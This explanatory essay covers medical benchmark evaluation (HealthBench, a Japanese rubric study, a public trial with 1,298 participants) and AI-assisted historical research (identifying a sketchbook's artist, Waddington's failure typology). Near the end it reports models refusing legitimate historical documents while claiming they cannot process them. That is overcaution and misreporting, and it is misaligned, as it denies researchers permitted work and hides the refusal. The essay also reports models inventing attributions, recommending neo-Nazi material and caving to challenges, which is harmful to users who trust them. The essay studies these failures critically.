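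Reply length matters a lot when comparing these scores with older ones. OpenAI previously published scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o, 59.8 for o3 and 67.2 for GPT-5 with thinking, apparently without correcting for length. GPT-6 Astra's uncorrected score is 56.9, about 10 points below GPT-5's. Astra's replies average only 1,760 characters, so they probably miss criteria that longer replies would have met. The lower score is unlikely to reflect weaker medical knowledge.

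The same effect complicates a comparison with doctors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored replies written by physicians. A physician who writes four sensible sentences will miss many of the criteria, as Claude did when it gave short answers about the Chinese examinations.

OpenAI now believes HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling" for leading models, and recommends the Professional version for measuring further progress. OpenAI's system card compares only its own models. Artificial Analysis' *Todos los índices de capacidades*, which covers models from several companies, puts Claude Opus 5.5 first on a health and medicine index with 61, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 52.

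### The right advice in the wrong country

Medical advice depends on where the patient lives, because countries differ in their emergency numbers, approved drugs, screening programmes and thresholds for high blood pressure. Hisada and colleagues measured how much this matters by marking the same replies twice, once with a machine-translated HealthBench rubric and once with a version that Japanese doctors had adapted.

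In one conversation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, the user has acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5, replying in Japanese, advised calling 119 for an ambulance, not driving, and using Japan's #7119 advice line. The reply scored 84% under the adapted rubric but 51% under the translated one, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalised the reply for leaving out aspirin. The verdicts differed on only 4 of the 25 criteria. The criterion about calling an ambulance was worth 9 points. Of the 54 replies from 18 models, none met the translated version of that criterion and 48 met the adapted version.

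Across all 79 conversations, the average score rose by less than 3 points and the ranking of models stayed much the same. A developer who looked only at the ranking would conclude that translation was good enough and miss that the rubric penalised correct advice.

The adapted rubric also shows real gaps in knowledge, mostly in weaker models. On the criteria specific to Japan, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 68%, while Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 21%. On the whole test, they scored 63% and 32%. Further training on Japanese text raised Qwen3-8B's score on the Japan-specific criteria by about 17 points. It raised the score of a version four times the size by 6 to 8 points, probably because the larger model already had more of this knowledge.

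Medical training made much less difference. Weblab-MedLLM is a version of gpt-oss-120b further trained on material derived from Japanese medical papers, textbooks, guidelines and exams. It scored only about 1 point higher than the original on the Japan-specific criteria, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence against medical training in general, because it compares only one pair of models and they ran in different numerical formats.

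Every reply in the study was in Japanese, so the results can't separate difficulty with the language from gaps in knowledge of Japanese healthcare. The doctors also adapted only conversations with patients and other members of the public.

### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

HealthBench scores only the model's reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured what people understood and decided after using a model.

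Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions, such as gallstones, pneumonia and hay fever. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five responses: self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

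The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants judged up to two scenarios each, giving 600 judgements per group. For each scenario, they chose one of the five responses and named the conditions they had considered. The conditions counted as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

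The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
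| Participant chooses the best response | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model had higher odds of naming a relevant condition, 1.76 times those of people with one. If a third of the people with a model succeeded, about 47% of those without one would have. People without a model were also more likely to name one of the serious conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

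The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do. Across all four groups, 43% of choices were correct, where random guessing would give 20%. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

### Where the information was lost

The first three rows of the table show how often the model, and then the participant, identified a relevant condition. Averaged over the three models, the rate fell from 95% when the model was given a complete written case to 69% when a person described the symptoms. It fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the person's final answer. Because the second drop was larger, teaching people to describe their symptoms better would solve less than half of the problem.

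Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In a conversation about gallstones, the participant never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked about.

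Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o similar messages describing a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache began suddenly, a typical sign of bleeding around the brain, which was the diagnosis the doctors had in mind. That detail may explain the difference, but the first reply was still bad advice, because a severe headache with a stiff neck can also mean meningitis.

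The models made other mistakes that no participant could have prevented. One told a participant to call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. In two conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones when the participant gave more detail.

Participants then had to choose among the suggestions. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 39% of these were on the list, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

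The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, more often than people in the control group found one themselves, yet the people who used models named fewer relevant conditions than the control group. This may be because a health service web page lists the symptoms of one condition together, so readers can compare them with their own, while a chatbot may mention the same condition in half a sentence among several others. The study didn't test this explanation.

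Participants who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Tests that failed to predict the result

Bean and colleagues checked whether a developer could have foreseen these failures without recruiting participants. They gave the models 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model succeeded on the matching scenario.

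They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and chose the best response 57% of the time. They also varied far too little, choosing the best response either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario. Their scores at naming conditions were unrelated to those of real participants.

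Developers like simulated patients because they are cheap and can run without breaks. But a model playing a patient writes clear messages and reads the whole reply, while the real participants' difficulties began with messages and replies that communicated less well.

### Would a newer model help?

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ are obsolete, and the study doesn't show how people would do with current models. Newer models should at least give better advice when they have the facts. That would help, because even with the full scenario the 2024 models chose the right response only 56% of the time, so a person who gave them every detail and followed their advice exactly would still often have gone to the wrong place.

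The models had little room to improve at naming conditions, so improvement would have to come from asking about missing symptoms and making the most likely or most dangerous explanation stand out. Higher HealthBench scores are only weak evidence of progress on either, because HealthBench's conversations are fixed and no user has to act on the reply. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit.

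The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to play a part. Someone in real pain can describe it first-hand and has a stronger reason to read carefully, but may also be frightened. The scenarios used common conditions that participants might already have recognised. With a rare disease, a model's own knowledge would be less reliable, but a search engine would also be less useful to someone who didn't know what to look for, so either could turn out to be more helpful.

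### Doctors who use a model

The evidence is mixed on whether doctors use models better than the public does, even though doctors know which symptoms matter and can reject a poor suggestion. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* describes a randomised trial in which access to a language model did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model alone scored 16% higher than they did. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for radiologists reading chest X-rays, who did no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone.

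A trial in complex cardiology had a better result. Cardiologists assessed cases either alone or with help from AMIE, a specialised medical system. Three specialists, who didn't know which assessments had involved AI, preferred the assisted ones in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted ones in 32.7%. The trials used different systems, doctors and marking methods, and it isn't clear which of these explains the different results. They also measured the quality of doctors' reasoning and assessments, not whether patients got better.

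## Research beyond stored knowledge: an anonymous sketchbook from 1808

Doctors already knew the right answers in the medical tests, both for the exam questions and for the symptoms. Historians also ask questions that nobody has answered in print, which a model can't answer by recall.

Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, had early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and asked it who drew an unsigned sketchbook at Yale University's Beinecke Library (Humphries, 2026, *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*). After searching for 22 minutes, the model named the Vicomte de Chabot, a little-known French nobleman, and pointed to a journal that could confirm the answer.

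### Clues in the drawings

The sketchbook records a journey in 1808 from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trading post on Lake Superior, and back. Yale bought it from a bookseller in 2020. It has 84 pages, 34 of them with drawings or watercolours, and it shows places around the Great Lakes that were gone within a few years. Humphries had spent many hours trying to identify the artist, and he expected the model to fail.

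Most of the pictures have short captions, but only three have dates. The artist started the book in March 1808 with a view of Newfoundland from a passing ship, so he or she had probably just crossed the Atlantic. Later pages show the fortifications at Chambly, near Montreal, and Chaudière Falls, in what is now Ottawa, with the date 8 June. The handwriting is distinctive, with *d*s whose long tails curl back around the word.

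These clues give an itinerary but no name. Thousands of people travelled the same route in the early nineteenth century, according to Radar Digital's account of the model's search, *GPT-6.2 Astra identifies author of 1808 album in 22 minutes* (2026).

### From a diary entry to a footnote

Chabot had served in the British Army and spent part of 1808 in Canada. Joseph Frobisher, a fur trader in Montreal, wrote in his diary entry for 6 June 1808 that Chabot had left for the interior with William McGillivray and William McKay. This fits the sketchbook, where the picture of Chaudière Falls is dated two days later.

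The entry made Chabot a good candidate, but the June dates fit McGillivray, McKay and anyone else in their party equally well. The view of Newfoundland makes a visitor more likely than a Montreal fur trader, though it doesn't rule out other passengers from the same ship.

The model then found a footnote in Juliette Reboul's 2014 doctoral thesis that cited Chabot's travel journal. The thesis is about people who fled the French Revolution, and the footnote has nothing to do with sketches or furs. Humphries told TechCrunch that historians of the fur trade would never have read it, according to *Остання модель OpenAI розкрила історичну таємницю* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview.

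The journal was in a paper archive, with microfilm copies at Cleveland State University, so the model could not read it. The model predicted that examining the journal would prove Chabot was the artist.

Humphries ordered copies of the journal, which has about 162 handwritten pages. Its dates and places matched the sketchbook's. Geekweek Interia's *Tajemniczy szkicownik sprzed lat. AI odkryła autora w zaledwie 22 minuty* (2026) reports that the handwriting looked identical to Humphries, although he says he is no expert. The best evidence was the entry for 18 June, in which Chabot wrote that he had arrived at Fort St. Joseph, on Lake Huron, and "made a sketch". He described the same view of the fort that appears in the sketchbook.

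A companion could have drawn the fort from the same spot on the same day, but the handwriting also matches Chabot's. Together, the evidence makes another artist unlikely.

The prediction could have failed, which makes the result more convincing than a good story about the sketches would have been. Humphries would have had to reject the answer if the journal had been in a different hand or had placed Chabot in Montreal on 18 June.

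He also gave the question to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which correctly named Chabot too, in about 35 minutes. It did not find the journal, so someone with only Fable's answer would have had no good way to confirm the name.

### What the model knew and what it looked up

The table separates the steps by where the information probably came from.

| Step | Result | Probable origin |
|---|---|---|
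| Reading the pictures and captions | An itinerary with a few dates | Scans of the sketchbook |
| Deciding where to look | Sources that name travellers on the route | Stored knowledge and search |
| Finding a candidate | Frobisher's entry for 6 June | Search |
| Finding the journal | Reboul's footnote | Search |
| Predicting what the journal would show | A test that the answer could fail | Reasoning about the evidence |
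| Checking the prediction | Chabot's entry for 18 June | Humphries |

The thesis may have been in the training data, so it is unclear how much the model recalled and how much it found by searching. Even so, the model is unlikely to have recalled the footnote unaided, since the thesis may have been the only training document that mentioned the journal.

Stored knowledge probably mattered more at the start, since a model that had learned nothing about the fur trade would have no basis for choosing Frobisher's diary. Running the same question without search would show how much of it the model could answer from stored knowledge alone. The model might suggest looking in fur traders' diaries but be unable to name Chabot.

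### Two people had already found the answer

Two people had already done what the model did when Humphries wrote in his first account that a human would be unlikely to replicate it. After he published the account, he heard from Abe Zettek, the curator at Fort William Historical Park. Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified Chabot two years earlier while working on an exhibition, and Zettek later found the journal as well. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) credits them and says that their research followed a very similar path to the model's.

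In January 2023 he sent the picture of Fort St. Joseph to Parks Canada, the agency that runs the site. Without his knowing it, his enquiry led to Zettek's investigation.

Zettek and Patterson reached the same answer independently, which strengthens the case that it is right. They had not put their findings online, so the model probably couldn't have copied the answer from its training data or a web page.

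The comparison of speed is less clear. Humphries argues that AI can outpace people, and 22 minutes is very fast. But the time between his email and Zettek's identification of Chabot doesn't measure how many hours the work took, because a curator has other things to do. Yale also hadn't put the sketchbook online when he sent the email, whereas the model could look through all of it. And the 22 minutes don't include checking the answer. Humphries began testing the model in late October and published on 24 November, so finding and confirming the answer took at most about a month.

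### One success among several attempts

The sketchbook was one of several problems from the fur trade that Humphries gave the model. On some of the others, it offered only tentative guesses about who the author might be. If the evidence was thin, that was better than inventing a firm answer. But the sketchbook is a success selected from a larger set, so it can't show how often a historian should expect such a result.

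Humphries wanted an obscure but well-defined problem with no solution online, and he chose one he had failed to solve himself. This makes the result more impressive, but the result is still subject to selection bias, because a failure on the sketchbook would have attracted far less attention.

WinFuture's *Code-Knacker* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, also helped to read, in about six hours, a coded letter from the Napoleonic Wars that nobody had managed to read in 217 years. *The leading AI models are now good historians*, an essay the historian Benjamin Breen wrote as recently as January 2025, now looks cautious. He praised the models of the time for skills such as transcribing sixteenth-century Italian handwriting, but said it remained to be seen whether they would lead to breakthroughs.

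Zettek's exhibition suggests a way to measure the success rate. Curators and archivists often know things they haven't published. If enough of them supplied anonymous documents whose authors they had already identified, researchers could count how many authors a model identified correctly, how many it got wrong and how many it left open. The answers would have to stay offline until the test was over.

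### Whether this is what historians do

Historians reacted calmly to the news, according to 凤凰网's *历史学家用AI查明200年匿名素描本作者，称AI仍有局限、自己对它很矛盾* (2026), a Chinese report on Business Insider's interview with Humphries. They asked about his method and joked that "Chabot" sounds like "chatbot". A Yale librarian welcomed the finding, though the university had not yet acted on it.

Some historians pointed out that a person could have done the same work. Humphries agreed in the interview, retreating from his first account. He now argued that few historians would do it, because the sources the model consulted mention hundreds of people, and checking each one would take years for a single sketchbook. This seems right for most archives, which hold far more unsigned documents than anyone has time to investigate.

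Other critics doubted that the case was typical of historical research. Humphries replies that mathematicians said something similar when AI solved the first of the Erdős problems, a collection of mathematical puzzles, and that AI then solved harder ones. He also points out that Zettek, a professional historian, was working on exactly this question.

Zettek's work shows that historians try to identify unknown artists, but not that the rest of their work is similar. The question of who drew the sketchbook has one right answer, which a single document could confirm. Historians can defend many answers to why the fur trade declined, and they disagree about which evidence matters. The comparison with mathematics is weakest for questions of this second kind, because no program can confirm an interpretation the way a computer can check a proof.

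Humphries also says the model's research ran "from end to end", which slightly overstates what it did, because he chose the question, ordered the copies, read the journal and recognised it as a valuable source in its own right. He is more ambivalent about the technology than the headline suggests, and he won't use it to write.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Presence of Absence* (Waddington, 2026), written for the Royal Historical Society, appeared eight days before Humphries's account and is less encouraging. Lorna Waddington, who teaches the history of genocide and political violence at the University of Leeds, draws on two and a half years of using language models for research. Models have helped her build archival databases in days instead of months, and one led her to Japanese foreign ministry records that she didn't know existed, much as Astra led Humphries to the journal. But she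 also documented failures in sessions with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Mistral and DeepSeek, and she groups these failures into four kinds.

She calls the first *structural absence*. In June 2025 she asked four leading models to explain effective forest management. All four answers were detailed but omitted Indigenous practices, which mainstream environmental research covers extensively. A newer model did the same in March 2026. The models supplied the missing material when she asked about it, so they had the information but didn't include it by default. Claude's short answers about the Chinese examinations had a similar weakness.

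*Representational distortion* means that a model misdescribes something that is there. Waddington asked one system to describe an antisemitic German election poster, and it identified a group of caricatured Jewish politicians as idealised "Aryans". This reverses the poster's message, and a blind researcher who relied on the description would have had no way to notice.

*Epistemic instability* means giving invented or shifting answers. For example, Gemini attributed a passage from *Mein Kampf* to the British military writer Basil Liddell Hart, dated it to 1932 and gave a plausible historical context to support this false attribution.

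Her questions about *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book from 1938, show how answers can change between sessions. ChatGPT first said that Julius Streicher wrote it, but Streicher was the publisher and Ernst Hiemer was the author. After she corrected it, ChatGPT mentioned a reference to the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, and she found the entry when she checked. In a later session, ChatGPT said that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. In another, it recommended a neo-Nazi edition as a scholarly resource.

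The remaining kind, *governed suppression*, has little to do with knowledge. Waddington gave one system a link to the Hossbach Memorandum, a record of a 1937 meeting at which Hitler discussed plans for war. The system replied that it didn't have the capacity to help. Another time, she uploaded the record of a conference between Hitler and his commanders. The system identified the title and date, then replied that it couldn't process the document. She interprets both replies as refusals presented as inability. The first could also have been an ordinary failure to open a link, but the second is harder to explain as a technical failure because the system had already begun to read the document.

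Waddington's examples show that these failures happen, but not how often. She reports sessions in which something went wrong but doesn't count those that went well, so her evidence is as selective as the story of the sketchbook. All the dated sessions took place before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, some of them in 2025. She argues that the failures are not bugs that developers will soon fix. The repeated forest question supports this for omissions, but one repetition is weak evidence, and her article doesn't describe a similar retest of the poster or the *Mein Kampf* passage.

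She is also slightly inconsistent in how she treats models' explanations of their own failures. After a second challenge, one model replied that it had "defaulted to a conventional Western forestry framework", and she treats this as an admission. Elsewhere she warns that a model's explanation of a failure is no more reliable than its other output. It is safer to follow the warning, because the reason a model gives for an omission may be made up.

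### Who can check the answer

Waddington noticed the mistakes about *Der Giftpilz* because she already knew the material. She concludes that only the people who need the tool least can notice such failures. A student might have come away with the wrong author and a link to neo-Nazi propaganda.

Arguing with the model is a poor substitute for this knowledge. An essay from the North American Conference on British Studies observes that ChatGPT sounds expert on obscure historical subjects but quickly backs down when a user challenges it. ChatGPT's agreement that Hiemer wrote the book was therefore weak evidence, because ChatGPT might have accepted a wrong correction too.

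Some tasks take more expertise to check than others. Before the sketchbook, Humphries had Astra correct an 8,002-row transcription of a handwritten account book, using 353 images of its pages. The model could check its readings with arithmetic, because quantities, prices and totals have to agree. A decoded letter is also some evidence that the key is right, because a wrong key is unlikely to produce sensible sentences.

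Checking the sketchbook took more work. Humphries had to obtain the journal, read handwriting from 1808 and judge whether it matched. He also had to interpret the model's replies, which he compares to legal disclaimers and which sometimes looked wrong until he understood them. Still, the model's replies identified which document to read and what it should contain, so a careful amateur with the same copies could probably have found the entry for 18 June.

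Courts and opposing parties can catch an invented precedent by searching for it, but checking the statements in the forest answers would not have revealed what they left out. Every statement could have been true and well sourced, and Indigenous practices would still have been missing. A reader can notice an omission only by knowing, or finding out elsewhere, what belongs in the answer.

One response is to practise on familiar material. History Workshop's *History and the Crisis in Higher Education* describes a historian who tried Microsoft's Copilot on their own completed research and concluded that it did not fully grasp what historical analysis is. Waddington runs a nine-week seminar series in which students compare models' answers with published scholarship. They learn, among other things, that they can't judge a model's review of a book they haven't read.

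Expert time may become the main limit on this kind of research. A model that takes 22 minutes per attribution could propose about 65 a day if it ran continuously. If each attribution depended on a journal that exists only on microfilm, a historian might need weeks to confirm one.
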